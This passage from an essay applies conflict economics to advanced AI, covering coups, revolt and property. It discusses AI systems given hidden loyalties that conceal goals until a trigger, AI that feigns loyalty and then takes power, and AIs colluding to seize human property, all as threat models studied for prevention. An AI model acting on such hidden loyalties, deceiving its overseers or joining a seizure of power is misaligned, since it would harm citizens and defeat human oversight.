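If N people could work and n of them raid instead, their condition for balance can be written as

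A(n) = λ · n/N

where A(n) is the fraction of output the raiders take, and λ is the share of income that labour would get if everyone worked. Suppose there are 100 people, and that one raider would take 1 per cent of output, four would take 2 per cent and nine would take 3 per cent. With labour's share at 60 per cent, about 3 people raid. If it falls to 30 per cent, 11 do, and if it falls to 20 per cent, 25 do.

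In this model, the number of raiders depends on wages relative to everything there is to steal. If AI doubled wages and quadrupled total income, labour's share would halve and the number of raiders would quadruple, even though every worker was better off.

In the model, a wage subsidy funded by a tax on capital would reduce the temptation to fight, but a cash payment to everyone would not, because raiders would get it too. The model assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much they have. If extra income matters less to people once their needs are met, a cash payment that covers those needs could make them less willing to risk their lives for more.

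The prediction also requires raiding to be more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole. That is true of most armed groups today, but it would not be true of a force of AI-controlled machines. For such a force, higher returns to machines in production could make fighting more expensive.

### Coffee, oil and civil war

Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested these ideas in Colombia's civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. They collected data on attacks, clashes and casualties in about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When the world price of coffee or oil changed, they compared how violence changed in municipalities that produced a lot of that commodity and in those that produced little or none. World prices depend mostly on events elsewhere, so fighting in a municipality is unlikely to have caused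 the price changes.

Coffee takes a lot of labour to produce, and its price fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. The working paper estimates that the fall led to 4 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 7 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 8 per cent more clashes and 6 per cent more casualties in the average coffee municipality than in areas without coffee. Wages also fell in the coffee municipalities, which would have made recruits cheaper.

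Oil production takes little labour, and higher oil prices had the opposite effect. The price rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality and 27 per cent in the average municipality with a pipeline. Local governments in oil areas also collected more revenue, which armed groups could steal or extort. In one case the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets.

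Dube and Vargas checked several other explanations, including the possibility that farmers had replaced coffee with coca, the raw material of cocaine. Satellite images showed no such shift in the coffee areas. The pattern also held for other products. Higher prices went with less violence for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, and with more violence for coal and gold.

Results from other countries are more mixed. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined the results of 46 natural experiments and found that commodity prices had no effect on conflict on average, but that higher farm prices reduced it and higher oil prices increased it. By its estimate, a 190 per cent rise in coffee prices in the 1990s cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent.

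The farm result is less secure than the oil result. When Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ between studies, the farm estimate shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while the oil estimate stayed the same. Some of the variation fits the theory. Higher banana prices worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit but not where smallholders did.

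Minerals that people dig by hand, such as diamonds from riverbeds, are an exception to the rule about labour. Mining them takes many workers, but higher prices still increase conflict, probably because armed groups can easily steal the minerals.

Full-scale civil wars had seemed to be another exception, because an influential study by Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found that price shocks had no effect on new conflicts. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) traces the disagreement over farm prices to how Bazzi and Blattman built their price index. They let each country's mix of exports change over time, so the index also picked up changes in the quantities sold. With a fixed mix, the same data on 118 low- and middle-income countries show that a typical rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) cuts the risk of a civil war starting by about 30 per cent.

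Ciccone also cites a study of 132 countries by Andersen and colleagues, in which higher oil prices escalated conflict where the oil was on land and reduced it where the oil was offshore. Rebels can attack a pipeline much more easily than a platform at sea, and offshore revenue can help a government pay soldiers or buy off opponents.

All this evidence comes from price changes in farming and mining, mostly in poor countries, and concerns people whom armed groups might recruit, so it is little evidence of how a wealthy company or an AI system would decide. It does suggest that a faction planning a seizure would recruit more cheaply if AI cut wages, and that easily captured prizes are more dangerous than equally valuable ones that are hard to capture.

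### When income moves from workers to owners

AI could reduce labour's share of income much further than any coffee slump. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) says capital's share may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which capital's share might approach 100 per cent if AI mostly replaces workers.

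Such a shift could also raise the output a winner keeps, because it is usually easier to capture machines and land than to get conquered people to work willingly. Suppose workers produce 60 of a total output of 100 and assets produce the other 40. A holder that seized control would keep everything the assets produce but only a third of what the workers produce, a total of 60. With an 80 per cent chance of success and a fighting cost of 5, the attempt has an expected value of 43, less than a peaceful share of 50. If automation cuts the workers' part to 20 and raises the assets' part to 80, the winner keeps about 87 and the expected value rises to about 64.

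Whether the holder then attacks depends on who owns the new assets. A company that owned enough of them to receive 70 at peace would have no reason to attack, but a military faction that owned none would have a strong reason, because the amount it could seize would have grown while its peacetime income had not. The danger is greatest when the people who command force have little claim on the gains.

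Some of the income might go to owners of things AI cannot make more of, such as well-located land or power grid connections. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), whether automation raises these *scarcity rents* depends on total spending on automated goods, not just their price. This contradicts the common assumption that automation must raise them because cheap goods leave more money to spend on land.

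The model's central equation is

rent = (β/γ) × (M − spending on automated goods)

where M is the economy's stock of ordinary resources, and β/γ measures how much people like the scarce good compared with other goods that AI does not produce. Take M = 100 and β = γ. If people spend 40 on automated goods, the rent is 60. If those goods become cheaper and spending falls to 20, the rent rises to 80. But if people buy so many more of them that spending rises to 60, the rent falls to 40.

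A fixed stock of chips may not earn a lasting rent. The rent shrinks towards zero if better software lets the same chips do ever more work while demand stays the same, but it continues if the chips put a hard limit on output and people want more than that. A holder of advanced AI tempted to seize chips would have to guess which case applied, and in the first case the chips might be worth little by the time it had seized them.

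Song used AI tools extensively to derive the results, and according to the paper, the proofs still needed a final human check. The equation above is easy to confirm because people in the model always spend on the scarce good in fixed proportion to what they spend on other non-automated goods. The assumption of competitive markets is more doubtful for AI, since a monopolist could keep its prices high as its costs fell.

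### Sharing under the threat of revolt

People who get little from an economy may try to take control of it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that this threat explains why European elites gave up some of their power in the nineteenth century.

In the simplest version of the theory, a revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. People outside the elite gain by revolting if the share of output that would survive, r, is larger than their peaceful share, s. The condition r > s is called the *revolt constraint*. Suppose the elite gets 70 out of 100 and everyone else gets 30. If half of output would survive a revolt, everyone else would have 50 after one, so the elite must give them another 20 to prevent it. If only a fifth would survive, they would have just 20, so the elite does not need to give them anything extra.

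Revolts are usually possible only at certain times, for example when a war or a financial crisis has weakened the state. This makes the elite's promises hard to believe. Suppose people value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. A revolt that brings them 50 a year is worth 500. If they will never get another chance, the best the elite can credibly offer is all 100 this year and the usual 30 a year afterwards, which is worth only 370, so they revolt.

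If chances to revolt return more often than about one year in five, the concessions people expect in later crises are enough to keep them peaceful. If the chances are rarer, the elite needs a way to commit to future concessions. Acemoglu and Robinson think extending the vote did this, because voters can keep demanding a share after the crisis has passed.

Some evidence supports this account. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who carried the Reform Act of 1832, said he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that English constituencies close to the farm workers' riots of 1830–31 elected more supporters of reform. But fear was probably not the only motive. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many in the elite wanted a wider franchise because it would make politicians spend more on public goods, such as sanitation, and less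 on favours.

AI could give people more reason to revolt but less chance of succeeding. Suppose half of output would survive a revolt, successful rebels would take all of it, and failed rebels would lose only their current income. If people receive 30 per cent of output in peacetime, they gain by revolting when their chance of success is above 60 per cent. If automation cuts their share to 10 per cent, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. But if automated repression reduced their chance to 15 per cent, the elite could cut the people's share to 7.5 per cent before they had anything to gain by revolting.

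### The intelligence curse

Rulers of countries that depend on oil can often pay for an army without educating or consulting the population. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have a similar effect everywhere. Governments and companies invest in schools, health and decent institutions partly because they need productive workers and taxpayers. If AI produced their income instead, they would lose much of that incentive.

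The argument is mainly about neglect, which does not require force. But neglect reduces the share people get under peace, which gives them more reason to revolt. A state that can function without its people is also more valuable to anyone who might seize it.

Trammell and Ho note that democracy and welfare states flourished after the Industrial Revolution. This may be because employers needed educated workers in cities, and education and city life helped those workers organise strikes. If that is why ordinary people gained power, they might lose it once robots do the work.

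They also think this view may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not need, above all the elderly. Taxpayers support a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats, and robot owners could support one too. The example is encouraging but not conclusive, because the elderly can vote, most of them once worked, and the people who pay for their pensions expect to need pensions themselves. None of this would necessarily be true of a permanently unemployed majority.

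The resource curse itself is disputed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Botswana has held regular elections since before it began mining diamonds. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that resources held back growth mainly in countries whose institutions already rewarded grabbing wealth over producing it. On this view, countries that have strong institutions when AI takes over most work would have a better chance of avoiding the curse.

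Using data going back to 1800, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic in the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appeared only after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s and began to collect most of the profit. If they are right, the danger depends on whether a ruler controls the income directly, not just on how much there is.

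In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning argued that oil revenue can support democracy in unequal countries. It lets governments help the poor without taxing the rich heavily, so the rich have less reason to back a coup. AI income could have the same effect if the state received it from a source the rich didn't already own, but it probably wouldn't if the rich owned the AI and were taxed on it.

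Drago and Laine's comparison with oil states may understate the problem, because oil states still need buyers for their oil and people to work as soldiers, doctors and administrators. A holder whose AI could do all of that work would need its population even less than an oil-rich ruler does.

### When sharing enlarges the prize

Sharing gains more widely does not always make fighting less attractive. In 1991, Colombia began to transfer more money to local governments, which spread public revenue more widely but also moved it to places where it was easier to steal. According to Dube and Vargas, armed groups' theft of local budgets became especially important afterwards.

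Sharing gains can also tempt the party that pays for it to fight. The company in the earlier example received 70 at peace and could expect 64 from a seizure. A new tax of 5 would leave it peaceful, but a tax of 10 would give it a reason to attack. If people needed an extra 10 not to revolt, no tax on the company could keep both sides peaceful. The government would need another source of money or a way to make seizure less profitable.

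Song shows that equalising one kind of wealth can make the overall division less equal. Suppose one group owns all the land and another has nearly all other income, and each can afford about half of the scarce goods. Dividing the land equally would leave the former landowners able to afford only a quarter of those goods. This would give them a new grievance, and they might have the means to act on it.

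A concession may strengthen the party that receives it. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries with wealth of 100 each have equal chances of winning a war, and one has a biased ruler who wants to attack. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and is enough to keep him peaceful, but a payment of 10 raises his chance of winning to 75 per cent, so he takes the money and attacks. Giving an AI holder cash might therefore be safer than giving it chips of the same value, which could add more to its strength.

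The form of people's share also affects what a winner can take. In the automated economy where assets produce 80 of the 100 units, suppose people receive 30 from a national fund. If control of the state brings control of the fund, a holder that seized power could stop the payments and keep the money, so its attempt would still be worth 64. Suppose instead that people own the assets behind those 30 units directly, and that taking them by force destroys two-thirds of the income. The winner would keep about 67 instead of 87, and the attempt would be worth 48. A holder with a peaceful share of 50 would therefore have reason to attack in the first case but not in the second, though people receive 30 in both.

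## Seizing the state when soldiers and officials can be replaced

Anyone who wants to take over a state needs people to carry guns, collect taxes and run ministries, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a plotter would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

### Why plotters need company

Whether a coup succeeds often depends on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued this in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with people who took part in coups in Ghana. The researcher Tom Davidson summarises Singh's reasoning in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*: few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most try to end up on the winning side even if they would have preferred the other.

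Suppose an officer values staying loyal to a government that survives at 10, joining a successful coup at 5, and being on the losing side at −50. He joins the coup if he thinks it has more than a 52 per cent chance of success. If he disliked the plotters enough to value joining a successful coup at 0, the threshold would rise only to about 55 per cent. His choice depends much more on which side he expects to win than on which side he prefers. An unpopular government can therefore last for years if each officer expects the others to defend it.

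A plotter's chance of winning, p, falls when soldiers refuse orders. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but legislators got in and voted to end it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

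When officials and workers refuse to cooperate, they lower retained output, r. Wolfgang Kapp and his allies took Berlin in March 1920 with little resistance from the army. Civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank would not give them money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society would not cooperate with it.

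### What loyalty costs

Plotters also have to make joining worthwhile. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each of whom earns 10 from an ordinary career and regards being caught as a loss of 40. If the coup has an even chance of success, each person will want at least 60 from a victory, since 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. If the state is worth 100,000 to the winner, the plotters must promise 60,000 of that to their recruits. If the chance of success is 80 per cent, each person wants only 22.5. If the plot needs only 100 people and has an even chance, the plotters must promise 6,000 in total.

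Governments have to pay for loyalty too. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni model a rich elite that can use an army to avoid sharing power. An army strong enough to repress the population is also strong enough to overthrow the elite. The elite can pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, accept the risk of a coup, or do without a strong army and allow democracy.

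Suppose soldiers would get 40 a year if they ruled, a coup has an even chance of success, and failure leaves them with nothing. They stay loyal if the elite pays them at least 20 a year. If sharing power would cost the elite 15 a year, sharing is cheaper than paying the soldiers. But if machines could do the soldiers' work for 5 a year, with no extra payment needed to keep them loyal, keeping power by force would be cheaper than sharing it.

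In this model, a new democracy that inherits a large army has no use for soldiers who specialise in repression, so the soldiers expect it to dismiss them. If they value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, a coup that brings them 20 a year indefinitely is worth 200 to them. A government that will dismiss them next year would have to pay the full 200 at once to prevent the coup. A foreign enemy can make a coup less likely, because the government will go on needing its soldiers and can credibly promise them 20 a year.

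By the same reasoning, soldiers who expect machines to replace them have a reason to stage a coup while they still can. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) offers some evidence from human forces. She found that rulers who set up presidential guards or militias to counterbalance the regular army made coups less likely to succeed, but resentment in the army could provoke new attempts. A ruler who automates the army might be in most danger from its soldiers before the automation is complete.

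### How often coups succeed

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, about half, succeeded. That rate overstates a typical officer's chance of success, because people mostly attempt coups when they think conditions are good. Singh found that coups led by the most senior commanders succeeded about twice as often as those led from the lower ranks. Senior commanders can more easily persuade everyone else that the outcome is already decided.

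Coups have become less common since the 1960s, despite a series in Africa since 2020, and they are rare in established democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) attributes their rarity in democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power are a more common danger. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades before it became authoritarian. Such a leader still needs officials, judges and police to cooperate.

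### Mass armies and political rights

States that need large numbers of soldiers may have to give them something in return. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies tend to be more equal when a larger share of their people serve in war. Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote". Parliament extended the vote to most men in 1909.

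Taxes show a similar pattern. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in 2010 that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than countries that did not. Conscripts could argue that the state should conscript wealth as well.

Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage later studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They concluded that railways made mass armies possible by letting states move and supply them, and that precise modern weapons then made such armies less useful. If soldiers had bargaining power because the state needed them, that power may have been shrinking long before AI.

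Mass armies do not always bring political rights. The Soviet Union had an enormous conscript army and no free elections, and the same is true of North Korea today. Conscripts gain bargaining power only if they can refuse to serve or fight badly without suffering too much for it. Many democracies have also kept voting rights for decades after ending conscription, so replacing soldiers would not necessarily end those rights.

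### The case for AI-enabled coups

In their Forethought report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts in areas like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time. They see three ways it would make coups easier.

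The first is AI staff who are loyal to one leader. A head of state might insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, or a chief executive might insist that AI engineers follow instructions without raising ethical objections. Either could do this without planning a coup, since obedient staff are useful for ordinary purposes. It is also hard to specify what a law-abiding system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. Forethought expects scrutiny to be weakest in a crisis, when governments are in a hurry.

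AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until a particular trigger appears. Davidson thinks that secretly giving a prominent system a hidden loyalty would be very hard today, but would get easier if AI replaced the people who now develop and check these systems.

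The last is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Few companies can afford to build leading models, and one that automated its research might gain a large lead over the others. Access could also narrow within a company. Many researchers now use the best models because their work requires it, but if AI took over that work, perhaps only a few executives or officials would still have access.

To see how these changes affect incentives, suppose a plotter keeps only a fraction a of what survives a seizure, after paying supporters. The basic inequality then becomes

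p·a·r·V − c > s·V

AI staff loyal to one leader could raise p because they would not refuse orders, a because they would not ask for a share, and r because they would keep the ministries running afterwards. Hidden loyalties mainly raise p, because fewer people would know enough to object. Exclusive access to advanced AI raises p by leaving opponents with weaker systems, and it may raise a because the plotter needs fewer experts.

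In the table, V is 100, the fighting cost is 2, and the plotter gets 5 if there is peace. The last column adds a loss of 20 if the attempt fails, to account for prison or worse.

| What AI changes | p | a | r | Value of the attempt | Value if failure also costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | −13 |
| Fewer people to pay | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | −4 |
| Fewer refusals | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
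| Administration continues | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.4 | −10.6 |
| All of these | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 55.6 | 51.6 |

The numbers are invented, but p, a and r are multiplied together in any version of the inequality. If failure carries a penalty, no single change is enough to make the plotter attack, but all of them together make an attempt worth ten times as much as peace. A state that automated its army but kept human civil servants would therefore be safer than you would expect from adding up the separate risks.

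### Testing the argument

Forethought considers a coup a serious danger even when several projects have powerful AI that could be used to stop one, though it thinks the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead. Davidson's reason is that a government decides which software runs on its own weapons, so citizens with equally good AI could not command a robot army, even if they could give better advice about it. Rival projects therefore seem a stronger check on a company than on a head of state.

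Outside suppliers also restrain a company more than they restrain a head of state. A company that overthrew its government would still depend on foreign chipmakers and on power stations that other people run, so it might retain little output. A head of state already has legal authority over most domestic suppliers, and a chip embargo could take years to hurt them.

Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to stage a coup. American fruit companies backed coups in Central America, but they were rich firms acting in very poor countries. Davidson suggests that arms manufacturers haven't staged coups because weapons need soldiers to operate them and because several companies would have to conspire. AI might remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant developer would not have to conspire with other companies.

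But a company would have to keep its plans secret, while a president could publicly demand obedient systems and claim to be entitled to them. An auditor might discover a hidden loyalty years later in a stored copy of the model. Davidson also expects weapons to be controlled by hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general-purpose model, with contractors and security staff checking them for foreign interference. He says it might prove impossible to keep secret control of them all.

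Forethought expects armies to be cautious about automating, but thinks that competition with other countries could overcome their caution and that a coup might need only part of the armed forces. By late 2026 AI had become much more capable at office and research work, but no army had replaced its soldiers with machines. Surveillance, legal work and administration don't require robots, so a leader could use AI to replace the officials who might refuse his orders well before he could replace the soldiers.

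Laws to prevent this may also come slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade while people and institutions still worked at their usual speed. A law that took two years to pass would then arrive after 20 years' worth of change.

Leaders of companies and states also have a lot to lose. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives. A plotter would also have to worry that the AI was only pretending to be loyal and would take power for itself. Filan thought even a one-in-20 chance of this might deter them. Davidson replied that companies already accept some of this risk when they release a model, and that training the model to be loyal to them need not add much to it. He agreed that a company worried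 about misaligned AI would hesitate to deploy its systems throughout the armed forces, which a coup would probably require.

A comfortable life restrains a leader only if he expects to keep it. Suppose the plotter in the table would lose office next year and go to prison, so that peace is worth −10 to him instead of 5. Even with the penalty for failure, he would now attack if AI only reduced the number of people he had to pay, because attacking is worth −4 to him.

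Forethought also suggests that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and would not spend years creating one. If so, how much someone could gain matters less than whether anyone is ever in the position described in the table's last row.

The need for accomplices may also protect the state for longer than it seems. Forethought notes that a coup leader could later replace even close allies with AI, so allies who understand this will doubt any promise of a reward. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 supporters wanted 60 from a victory. If they think there is only an even chance that the leader will pay, they will want 120 each, or 120,000 in total, which is more than the whole state is worth. If the plot needed only 100 people, it would cost 12,000, which the leader could still afford. Distrust among plotters therefore protects the state well only while a coup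 needs many people.

Davidson thinks an executive coup is most worrying in autocracies such as China and Russia, because their leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power. AI might strengthen a ruler there without any single moment that people would call a coup.

### When a government wants the company's systems

A government and an AI company can also come into conflict over who commands the company's systems. The government may tax the company, buy from it, regulate it or take it over. Automation also makes the company a better target for expropriation if its systems can keep working without its staff.

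Iran's oil industry shows what can happen when staff and customers refuse to cooperate. Iran nationalised it in 1951, British technicians left, and the major oil companies boycotted the oil. By 1952, production had fallen more than 90 per cent. In 1953, Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister who had carried out the nationalisation.

Law can stop an expropriation too, if officials obey the courts. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court had no troops to enforce its decisions, but when it ruled in June that he had no power to do this, he gave the mills back. If AI systems ran the government and obeyed only the president, such a ruling would have no effect unless he chose to accept it.

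### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over whether a company can limit how the government uses its AI went to court. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such terms, and the company refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the time that the department had also threatened to force the company to drop its limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government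 direct private industry.

The department excluded the company instead. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also let the government stop contractors from using them.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found the designation was invalid under the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy.

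On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority also held that the second law does not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

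On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials backed the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*), and a Trump-aligned group opposed it (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

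None of this was a seizure. The government stopped buying a product and kept contractors from using it, and the company went to court. Both sides have a serious argument about command. Elected governments are responsible for military operations, and a supplier that can veto an operation has power that voters did not give it. But Anthropic's limits covered work in which human soldiers and officials can refuse an order and an obedient AI would not. A rule that permits any lawful use protects people only as far as the law does, and Davidson thinks current American law might allow an army of robots that simply obeyed the president, though he considers this contrary to the Constitution's intent.

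Refusing can also be expensive. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic estimates its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company still listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November despite the dispute.

One supplier's terms do little to restrain a government that can buy an equally good model from another. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department, although it said its contract contained similar limits.

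## Arrangements meant to make seizure less attractive

While contract terms restrict what a holder may do with an AI system, other proposals try to change what the holder would gain by seizing control. They would give the holder more to lose, leave less for a winner to take, make an attempt harder, or make promises easier to believe. Some would still work if the holder no longer needed anyone else, but most would not.

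### Property rights for AI systems

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AI systems earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose by rebelling. He would wait to grant these rights until there are AIs whose goals stay much the same from one task to the next. People would no longer own AIs, but they could own land, chip suppliers and the companies that make AIs. Salib and Goldstein want similar rights so that AIs can hire people, but Assadi's argument works even if AIs have no use for human labour and people live entirely on income from what they own.

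People's safety would then depend on other owners' fear of being next. If AIs took everything people had, each AI might expect to lose its own property too, and those that did would work and invest less. The arrangement raises the share of output an AI holds in peacetime. It also lowers the output that would remain after a seizure, since the damage would spread to parts of the economy that nobody had attacked.

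Assadi compares people to Alaskans, who own roughly $1 trillion of property. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take it, but he thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He also cites Russia after 1918, when the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned grain. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from producers. Seizing it from people who produce nothing might do far less damage.

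Suppose people own assets that yield 10 per cent of total output, and AIs own the rest. If AIs could take those assets without a fight, they would gain as long as total output fell by less than 10 per cent. If people owned only 1 per cent, a fall of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter the AIs. People might therefore be safer with a small share than a large one, if seizing it would damage confidence just as much.

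A temporary slump deters seizure less than a permanent one would. Suppose output is 100 a year, people own 1 per cent of the assets, and taking them lowers output by 10 a year for five years. If the AIs value each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, they gain 20 from the assets but lose about 45 in the slump. At 99 per cent, they gain 100 and lose about 49, so seizure becomes profitable. Greater patience therefore makes seizure more attractive here, although it gave Thompson's AI a reason to tax people instead of robbing them.

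### Could AIs agree to exclude only people?

In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that AIs could choose to take property only from those who produce nothing, so an AI that still did useful work would have no reason to fear losing its own. Assadi replied that newer AIs will one day make such an AI obsolete too, and it will then live on its savings, as people do. He thinks an AI that expects this won't want a rule that takes property from those who produce nothing.

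His reply requires AI to keep improving long after people have stopped working. Filan imagined a world where AIs that would never become obsolete did 60 per cent of all work and weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay if the best AIs robbed people. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could also seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap systems might always be the best choice for simple jobs. They agreed that nobody knows how easy it will be to protect the computers.

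Suppose people hold 10 per cent of all wealth, and a weaker AI would become a ninth richer by joining other AIs in seizing it. The weaker AI should refuse if joining would give it more than a 10 per cent chance of losing everything later. But if it expects the others to go ahead anyway, refusing won't make it any safer. A rule against seizure therefore protects people only while most AIs expect the rule to hold.

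Assadi considers three possible replacement rules, which would limit property ownership to a single supreme AI, to AIs that coordinate far better than people can, or to AIs in general.

He thinks there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a single AI will improve itself very quickly with the chips it already has. That AI might then win everything, and property rights would do little to restrain it. He doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, because neural networks are too opaque for one AI to verify another's promises. He also notes that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the man could never understand its systems. He thinks mixed groups of people and AIs are at least as likely to form as a property system only for AIs, unless people unite the AIs by denying them all rights.

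History gives Assadi's argument only limited support. He says that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. The Mongols planned to turn China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But the Spanish and the British could rule more cheaply through local elites, and the Mongols wanted the taxes. They all needed the people they spared, so these cases are weak evidence about how a holder of advanced AI would act if it needed nobody.

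The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, and give up the rest of their territory. The Cherokees did so and adopted an American-style government, but Andrew Jackson's administration removed them anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because tribes further west stopped trusting American promises and fought. But there is little sign that the removal made white Americans fear for their own farms, whereas Assadi thinks AIs would struggle to exclude one group without losing confidence in property among themselves.

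Assadi accepts that colonists in Tasmania expropriated the native population completely and may have gained by it. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and to the fact that the two sides had no shared system of property and the Tasmanians had no authority the colonists could bargain with. Filan suggested that the gap between AIs and people would eventually be as large. Assadi replied that AIs and people will have shared a legal system for a long time by then. He still puts the risk of human extinction or something similar at 5 to 10 per cent if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

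AIs could also keep property rights but change what they protect. If AIs had most of the votes, they could set a land tax that people could not afford. This would not count as seizure, but people would still lose their homes.

### Getting rich within the law

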